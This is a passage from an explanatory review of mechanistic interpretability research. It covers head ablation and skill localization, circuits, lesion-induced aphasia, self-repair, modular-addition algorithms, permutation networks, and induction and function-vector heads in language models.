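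Code is much less localized in the Llama models, which keep more than three quarters of their coding score after losing five heads. The search method doesn't explain this, since removing the heads found by exhaustive search in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score by only 20 points. In the Qwen models, removing five heads eliminates nearly all of the coding score, but the damage is less specific to coding. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same lesion also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, by 9 points.

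The table only weakly supports Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more localized. They base it on larger models losing more points, but as a share of the intact score, the loss in maths shrinks as the Llama models grow, from 69% to 62% to 52%, and the Qwen models show no steady trend.

The number five is also somewhat arbitrary. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues list the top five heads found by each of four search methods. Only two maths heads appear on all four lists, and only one head each for code, swearing and rhyming. Those few heads have large effects. Removing a single maths head lowered the score from 78.5% to 50.4%, and removing a single head cut the number of swear words the model produced by 82%. The swearing test had only 12 prompts, so its figures are rough.

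### Universal heads and hazardous knowledge

Some heads matter for many tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and exclude them when searching for task-specific heads. The Llama models each have a few, all in the first two layers. Ablating one in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its maths score from 78.5% to 1.2%, its scores on two coding tests to zero, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about chance. The model often repeated a sentence of its reasoning over and over, and it answered every problem in one of the coding tests with a function that checks for prime numbers. The term "universal" is slightly too strong, because the model could still swear and rhyme about as well as before.

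These universal heads complicate the claim that skills are localized. The model depends on its five maths heads for maths, but removing one universal head lowers its maths score more than removing all five together. The remaining heads are specific to one skill partly because the universal ones were set aside.

The method failed on hazardous knowledge. The WMDP benchmark measures this with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five heads lowered the three scores by 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points, and no search method did much better. In the 3B model, removing a single head lowered them by 41, 20 and 15 points, to around 25%, the score expected from guessing.

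Bair and colleagues suspect that this head in the 3B model handles the format of WMDP questions, not the hazardous knowledge they test. Removing it also brought MMLU, which has a very similar format, down to chance, while hardly affecting most other skills. A developer who removed the head to improve safety might therefore have disabled only the model's ability to answer questions in that format.

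### One crossed pattern

Most of these results are single dissociations. The published scores measure each lesion's effect on the targeted skill and the general tests, but not the effect of removing the maths heads on code or the code heads on maths. The general tests may be less sensitive to damage than the tests of the targeted skill.

The scores for Llama 3.2 3B do contain a double dissociation, although Bair and colleagues do not present it as one. They report the two lesions separately, and combining them gives this pattern:

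| | Maths | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Five maths heads removed | 24.8 | 59.2 |
| Multiple-choice head removed | 64.4 | 23.7 |

Each lesion leaves one score almost unchanged and removes most of the other's margin above chance. A single shared resource cannot explain this, so the two sets of heads have different functions. But if Bair and colleagues are right about the format, the lesions separate maths from answering a certain kind of question rather than from knowledge. Other pairs of skills overlap more. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, one head is among the top five for both maths and rhyming.

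The lesioning method itself could also cause some of the damage. A head rarely outputs exactly zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can put later layers in a state they never encountered in training. That would probably lower scores on the general tests too. The maths lesions hardly lower those scores, so this is an unlikely explanation for the maths results.

### Separate circuits for grammar and reasoning

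The task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept these heads and switched off most of the others, the models performed poorly. To find a set of parts that can do a task alone, researchers instead have to start with the whole network and test how much of it they can disable while it still does the task.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) used this approach to test an idea from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists argue that one network of brain regions handles language, while reasoning and knowledge of the world depend on other networks. If language models were organized the same way, formal skills such as grammar would share a circuit, and functional skills such as reasoning would use others.

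They chose five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and five functional ones, such as naming the capital of France. They looked for circuits in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the largest their methods could handle. Each circuit is a set of connections between heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. To test a circuit, they fed the model a normal prompt but replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from an altered prompt, such as one with "key" instead of "keys". As in activation patching, they scored the circuit by how much of the difference in output between the two prompts it recovered. They used the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85%.

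These circuits were small. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the largest circuit, for remembering the colours of objects, contained 3%. But when Hanna and colleagues built circuits out of whole heads and MLP layers, they needed around a quarter of the model. A head counts in full even if only one of its many connections matters, so the same skill looks much more distributed when measured this way.

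The overlap between two circuits was measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 would score 20/180, or 0.11, which was also the median across all pairs of tasks. The median was slightly higher for two formal tasks, at 0.15, and was 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. Two grammar tasks use mostly different connections, so the models have no single grammar circuit.

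Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, and here the two groups did separate, though weakly. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When circuits were run on tasks from the other group, the medians were only 1% and 5%. Automatically grouping the tasks by these scores also separated the formal tasks from the functional ones. This suggests that the most important connections are shared within a group even if most of the others aren't.

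Every circuit included every MLP layer, which fits poorly with the idea of small, separate circuits. These layers form what Hanna and colleagues call a backbone running through the whole depth of the model, and leaving it out of the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less. Bair and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so they could not have found this backbone. In some models, five heads may be the only attention heads that matter much for maths, but they work with MLP layers throughout the model.

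### Aphasia in language models

Another group of studies, all from 2026, tests whether damaging different parts of a model impairs its language in different ways. In people, brain damage can cause halting speech (Broca's aphasia) or fluent but incoherent speech (Wernicke's aphasia), depending on where it occurs.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set some or all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero, and repeated this throughout five models of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model checked each of the 112,426 outputs for symptoms from a clinical list. Damage to attention and damage to MLP layers caused symptoms about equally often, in 57% and 59% of outputs, but MLP damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage led more often to problems with fluency and the sounds of words.

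The location of the damage is reliably but only weakly related to the kind of failure. Unclear meaning was the symptom on which MLP damage stood out most, yet its rate after MLP damage was only 2.2 percentage points above the average for all lesions. The models also broke down differently from people. They got stuck in repetition four times as often, and none of 255 model outputs matched a classical syndrome, compared with 50 of 306 samples of human speech.

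Model design may affect how separable the deficits are. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer has many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE, which uses 8 of its 64 experts per layer for each token, with OLMo, an ordinary dense model. The researchers trained copies of both on transcripts of patients with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the units by how much they contributed to that training. They then damaged up to 2% of the top-ranked units and gave the models a text version of a standard aphasia test.

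In both models, these lesions did more harm than random lesions of the same size. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions soon lowered the score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, and the gap grew with the size of the lesion. The units linked to each type of aphasia also corresponded more clearly to particular points of grammar in OLMoE. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE's deficits are more localized.

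The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A single overall score cannot show a double dissociation, because it only measures whether one lesion is worse than another. The units also differ in size. In OLMoE a unit is an entire expert, but in OLMo it is one dimension inside an MLP layer, which could account for some of the apparent difference between the models.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that such lesions find separate language functions. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech, then asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would produce a given type of aphasia, and found such sets in 54 of 66 cases. Removing 101 heads from one model made it produce "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell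 me."

But the Broca and Wernicke lesions overlapped. For the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times that expected by chance. A head whose removal made a story more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too. On new prompts, the lesioned models still produced damaged language, but they showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had found heads whose removal makes a Cinderella story Broca-like, much as the lesions of the microprocessor found transistors whose removal stops *Donkey Kong*.

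Steering transferred much better. For each type, the authors took a direction from the difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts and added it to an intact model. The classifier labeled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as the intended type. A direction captures whatever distinguishes the two types in these models better than a set of heads does. However, the Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, so most of what they represent is common to both types of aphasia.

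### Self-repair

Lesions can also make a part look less important than it is, because other parts may compensate for its loss. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the model continues with "Mary", mainly because three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablated these heads, other heads took over part of the job. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another compensated.

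Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text instead of specially built sentences. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right token's logit by writing straight to the output. Self-repair is then

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

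If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head.

Part of self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the final vector by its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others' tends to shorten this vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the rescaling boosts the rest by 2%. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which the boost raises to 9.69. The logit therefore drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head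 has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Another part of the repair comes from heads that normally work against the answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied two such heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of a word that the model is already about to repeat from earlier in the text. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the answer's score by less, and this accounts for 39% of the repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is an opposition between heads that already exists in the intact model. On this view, when the heads on one side are ablated, the heads that oppose them have a weaker effect.

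That explanation is probably incomplete. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text from Pythia-410M, another small model, one after another. Suppression faded almost to zero, as the balance account predicts, but backup heads also contributed more, so some heads do appear to compensate for missing ones.

The backup heads are easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the eight known backups to GPT-2 small's name movers. When it ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were ablated raised this to 94%. The name movers and backups together make up 11 of the 144 heads, or 8%, so the skill is fairly localized even though ablating one head at a time would miss most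 of these heads.

Self-repair can also make a skill look more evenly spread than it is. For example, three heads might have direct effects of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so that the first provides 63% of the total. If the rest of the network makes up for 0.3 of the effect lost when the first head is removed, but for none of the loss from the others, then removing each head on its own will show effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first head then appears to provide only 40% of the total and to be no more important than the second.

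This affects how to interpret failures to localize a skill. If each test ablates 1% of the heads at random, only about one in 10,000 tests will remove both a given head and its backup, so the regression used by Bair and colleagues is unlikely to detect the pair. An exhaustive search that tests all the heads again after each removal can find backups, and it did find more damaging sets than a single round of testing. For swearing in Llama 3.1 8B, the exhaustive search removed 87.5% of the swear words, while ablating the top five heads from a single round removed 59.9%. Backups would explain the gap, but so could other interactions between heads.

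The weak results for code in Llama could therefore reflect either distribution or redundancy. So could Roll and colleagues' finding that ablating single layer components in a 7-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms, while damaging several layers at once did. For hazardous knowledge, the exhaustive search failed too, so one or two hidden backups are an unlikely explanation, though a larger number might explain the result.

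### What the lesions left unexplained

For maths and swearing, lesions locate the skill and give a fair amount of control over it, since they can remove most of it without much harm to the model's general scores. They reveal far less about how the model does the task. Removing the single head that accounts for most of the swearing in Llama 3.1 8B would have the same effect whether that head retrieves the words, recognizes that the prompt calls for them, or counteracts a tendency to avoid them.

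Ablation helped researchers pick out the heads whose function they know, but a large drop in the score only gave them a reason to study those heads. They learned what the heads do by other means. Bair and colleagues looked more closely at two of the maths heads, which appear to read the numbers the model has to combine. McDougall and colleagues explained copy suppression by examining which words the heads attend to and how this changes the model's predictions.

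Hanna and colleagues came closer to finding everything a task needs, but a circuit of this kind lists connections without explaining what passes along them. Their circuit also includes every MLP layer, and researchers disagree about what those layers do in general. Even a complete explanation of the two maths heads would cover only how the numbers reach the place where the model uses them, not how the model then adds them.

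## Why could modular addition and induction be explained?

Researchers know in detail how a small network adds two numbers, though nobody has fully worked out how a large language model does it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it takes three tokens as input, the two numbers and an equals sign. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get the other pairs right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

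### Addition as rotation

The network treats each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a as the point at angle wa on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). These coordinates come from the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

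cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 from sums of 113 or more, because whole turns don't change the cosine.

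Adding 3 and 4 modulo 5 with k = 1 shows the steps. Each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give

cosine: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sine: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

This is the point at 144°, where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

| Answer c | Angle between the sum and c | Score |
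|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | −72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | −144° | −0.81 |

With 113 possible answers, one frequency doesn't separate them well enough. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total is 0.008, while the right answer's is 2. An answer that is wrong by 16 still gets 1.96 out of 2, but adding a third frequency, k = 52, gives it only 1.30 out of 3. The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

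The identities require the network to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. Here the weight on a is roughly one half plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. The information being moved also consists of sines and cosines, so the result contains products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Two heads compute such products, each at one frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the embedding, and the MLP layer forms the products for the remaining frequencies.

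### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that assigns all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
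| 433 neurons replaced by formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Only ten directions of the MLP layer kept | 0.00000012 |
| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

The 433 neurons are the ones whose activation closely follows a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The ten directions are the patterns across neurons from which the output weights read the sine and cosine of w(a + b) at the five frequencies. Removing these directions makes the network worse than guessing. Keeping only these directions halves the loss, so the rest of what the layer computes makes the network's predictions worse.

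They repeated the analysis on four more networks that started from different random weights. Each network used its own three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues detect progress that ordinary tests missed. When they restricted earlier versions of the network to the five frequencies it would later use, they found the algorithm forming gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The loss on unseen sums hardly moved during that time because the network still contained its memorized answers. The network generalized only as training removed those answers.

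This comes close to a full account of the algorithm by the standards set out earlier, but 79 neurons don't fit the formula well and the predicted scores leave 5% of the variation in the real ones unexplained.

### Many neurons, few frequencies

Modular addition in this network is distributed across components but localized in terms of frequencies. All four heads take part, and so do at least 433 of the 512 neurons (85%). Setting the heads' outputs to zero raises the loss to 24.3. However, the capability depends on only five of the 56 distinct frequencies.

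Most of the neurons fall into five groups, one for each frequency. For example, 44 neurons work at k = 14, and their weights to the output contain almost only that frequency. The network therefore does the same computation five times in parallel and adds the results. The five computations differ only in k, so understanding one is enough to understand them all.

A closely related task, multiplication modulo a prime, shows how much the choice of coordinates matters. Networks can learn it, but researchers struggled to explain how, because the solutions seemed to need every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using the wrong frequencies. Every nonzero number modulo 5 is a power of 2: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³ (since 8 leaves a remainder of 3). To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 2⁵. The powers repeat every four steps, so this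 equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. In the paper, rewriting a network's weights in frequencies of the exponent instead of the number left only a few frequencies, and the neurons fell into clean groups. Someone who had measured localization in the ordinary frequencies would have wrongly predicted that multiplication was much harder to interpret than addition.

Networks other than transformers can also learn the rotation method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a diffusion model trained to add numbers shown as pictures. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. The detailed analysis covers only the simplest version of the task, in which each number always has the same picture.

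### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

Even for modular addition, an explanation of one network may not apply to another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They call the rotation method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but instead of adding the two angles it takes the midpoint between the two points. This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The network then works out which line the midpoint is on, much as one might work out which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. The score for answer c is

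|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, so the right answer stands out less in a pizza network. In the example modulo 5, the right answer to 3 + 4 scores 0.81 instead of 1, and the right answer to 1 + 4 scores 0.31. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. Several circles with different frequencies solve this problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

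Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by restricting networks to one circle at a time. In a network whose attention weights they held constant, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with its main circle alone and 91% with three circles, while a clock network got all of them right with three.

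Which algorithm a network learns depends on details that seem unimportant if you look only at its answers. Zhong and colleagues varied how freely the attention weights could change and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks with weak attention, which learned the pizza algorithm, and networks with strong attention, which learned the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. The boundary makes sense because the clock multiplies its inputs, which attention does well, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily compute.

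Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither description. Among the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used a messier version of the same idea.

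McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which two remainders can identify a number. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. At k = 14, for instance, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. The answer is the number that belongs to the right group at every frequency.

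This view also helps explain why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. The networks Nanda and colleagues studied used three to five.

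The clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depending on how much detail the description includes. The description they share explains how many frequencies a network needs, but predicting which sums a network will answer with the lowest confidence requires knowing which of the two it uses.

### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every step can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two teams examined small networks trained to combine these rearrangements and reached different conclusions about how the networks worked.

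In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalization of the rotation method. The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for doing a, then b, then the reverse of c, and it is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score. Two of the score patterns this theory predicts explained 85% of the variation in one network's scores, and using only these two lowered its loss by 70%.

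Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the neurons carry out simple tests. Suppose one rearrangement moves object 1 to position x, and the next moves whatever is in position y to position 5. Together they move object 1 to position 5 only if x = y. A neuron can test for this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracting the number for y from the number for x. The result is zero if the positions match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and each final position, are enough to identify any rearrangement. (Stander and colleagues call the sets of rearrangements that these tests pick out cosets.)

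This account correctly predicted that the neurons would work better if they output the absolute value instead of replacing negative values with zero, although the network never trained that way. Replacing negative values with zero makes each neuron treat about half of the mismatches as matches, and other neurons have to make up for this. When Stander and colleagues made the change in 128 networks, the average loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

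Ablation could not settle the dispute. Both teams had used it to confirm that the network's performance depended on the parts they described, and Stander and colleagues point out that this evidence is consistent with either account. The teams largely agreed on which parts of the network mattered but disagreed about what those parts computed.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side had described a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, a network learns a small set of points in space, such as the corners of a regular shape, and each rearrangement of the objects swaps these points. This explains why the networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs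 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

As a harder test, Wu and colleagues also tried to use each explanation to prove a network's accuracy with less computation than trying every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Their new one guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and they say they understand only about half of the networks they examined. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. A successful intervention of this kind is therefore only modest evidence for an explanation, even in a network with one hidden layer.

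### Addition in language models

In language models, heads and MLP layers seem to handle different parts of arithmetic. Two of the maths heads that Bair and colleagues found by ablation appear to read the numbers in the problem. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced sums through several models and concluded that a few heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Ablating the heads therefore removes the ability to add because the MLP layers no longer receive the problem.

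Nikankin and colleagues then looked at the MLP neurons that mattered most, about 200 per layer, or 1.5%. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the problem and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For 47 + 25, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 65 and 80, and another might raise the scores of answers ending in 2. Only 72 fits both patterns. The researchers found no single procedure like the one people learn at school. They called what they found a "bag of heuristics", because each rule is crude and the rules work in no particular order. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem did more harm than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

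In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a more orderly account of how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add. These models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 roughly as a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and the rest traces circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10, for instance, represents the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models use a version of the clock algorithm to combine the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum. When they replaced internal states with states built from the fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add.

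The heuristics and the helix may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 and is active only near the peak will boost answers with a particular last digit, and one that follows a wave of period 100 will boost a range of answers. If so, the helix account would be the better one, since it would replace a long list of separate rules with a few waves. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain an important step. They showed that the MLP layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but not exactly how.

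Localization would have been a poor predictor of difficulty here. In the toy network, 85% of the neurons take part in addition, and researchers can write down almost the whole procedure. In the language models, 1.5% of the neurons in each layer do most of the computation, and a central step is still unclear. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a language model does thousands of other things, so any one skill is bound to use a smaller share of its neurons. But this is also a problem for the hypothesis, since a skill could become more localized by this measure simply because the model grew and learned other things.

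### How induction heads work

Induction fits the hypothesis much better, because the capability depends on a few heads and people understand what those heads do. Suppose a text mentions "Petra Novak", and some time later the name "Petra" appears again. A model with induction heads will predict "Novak". To keep things simple, assume that each name is a single token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

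1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at "Novak" now contains a record that the preceding token was "Petra".
2. When the model reaches the second "Petra", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Novak".
3. The induction head copies "Novak" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

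The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head must write first. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so a short description can cover a very large number of inputs.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues first described this circuit in 2021, in two-layer models without MLPs, where they could trace it through the weights. In 2022, many of the same researchers, led by Catherine Olsson, made a much broader claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this measure improved during training just as induction heads appeared,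 and removing the heads made it worse.

The evidence for larger models was less direct. Weights are much harder to analyse in models with MLP layers, so the paper defined induction heads there as heads that copy repeated sequences. This definition is good for finding such heads, but it doesn't establish that the same two-step circuit produces the copying. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, notes that the theory covers models with two attention layers thoroughly but leaves out MLP layers.

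### Function vectors and few-shot learning

In-context learning often means few-shot learning, which is more specific than predicting later tokens better. The prompt gives a few examples of a task and then a new case, such as "hot: cold, up: down, big:", and the model has to continue with "small". Induction alone can't do this, because "small" hasn't appeared in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry internal states that represent the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the example answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. If this made the right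 answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave, in the second pass, to the token that had come next in the first.

The top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors were mostly different. They did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

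Removing the top induction heads lowers accuracy on few-shot tasks, but some of those heads also carry function vectors, which confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the gap between the two effects was wider in larger models.

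On the older measure, which compares the 500th and 50th tokens, induction heads instead mattered more in all but the smallest models. The 2022 paper was therefore right about what it measured, but this turned out to be a different capability from few-shot learning. Researchers can correctly localize "in-context learning" in different heads if they use the term for different capabilities.

The two kinds of head also seem to be related in how they develop. In seven models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no case of the reverse. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this properly would require suppressing induction heads during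 training to see whether function vectors still form.

This comparison helps test whether localization predicts interpretability, because both sets contain the same share of the same models' heads. People can describe step by step how an induction head finds and copies a token. They also know where function vectors are located and can use them to control behavior, since adding the right vector makes most of these models do a task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and that some of them behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens while others don't. But none of this explains how a model gets from a list of word pairs to a vector that means "give the opposite".

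### What the successes had in common

Researchers could produce all the inputs they needed to study modular addition and induction, and they knew the right answer to each. No one can list every input that calls for planning or honesty. Nanda and colleagues could test all 12,769 sums, and researchers can use repeated sequences of random tokens to isolate induction from everything else a model has learned about language.

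Both capabilities also had suitable coordinates. For induction these were the tokens, since a head's attention weights show directly which token it draws on. For modular addition they came from well-developed mathematics. That mathematics didn't tell anyone in advance what the network would do, and Sharkey and colleagues cite modular addition as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. But once Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations were periodic, the mathematics to describe them already existed.

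The most important property the two share may be that a single rule covers many cases. In modular addition, one formula with different values of k describes hundreds of neurons, and in induction, one matching rule handles every pair of tokens. A bag of heuristics lacks this property if each neuron needs its own description. Training conditions probably helped produce the single rule in modular addition. The networks did not generalize unless training included some form of regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. According to Nanda and colleagues, the penalty favours the rotation algorithm because that algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does.

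Some of the apparent pattern also comes from how researchers chose their cases. They picked small networks and clean tasks because they expected to succeed, and failures are less likely to become well-known examples. But these advantages did not guarantee an explanation. The permutation networks had one hidden layer and a perfectly defined task, and Wu and colleagues could draw on a century of relevant mathematics, yet they could account for only about half.

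## Can a skill have a known location and still resist explanation?

Researchers have partly located factual recall but have not explained it. For example, they know roughly which layers of one model retrieve the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, but not how those layers do it.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

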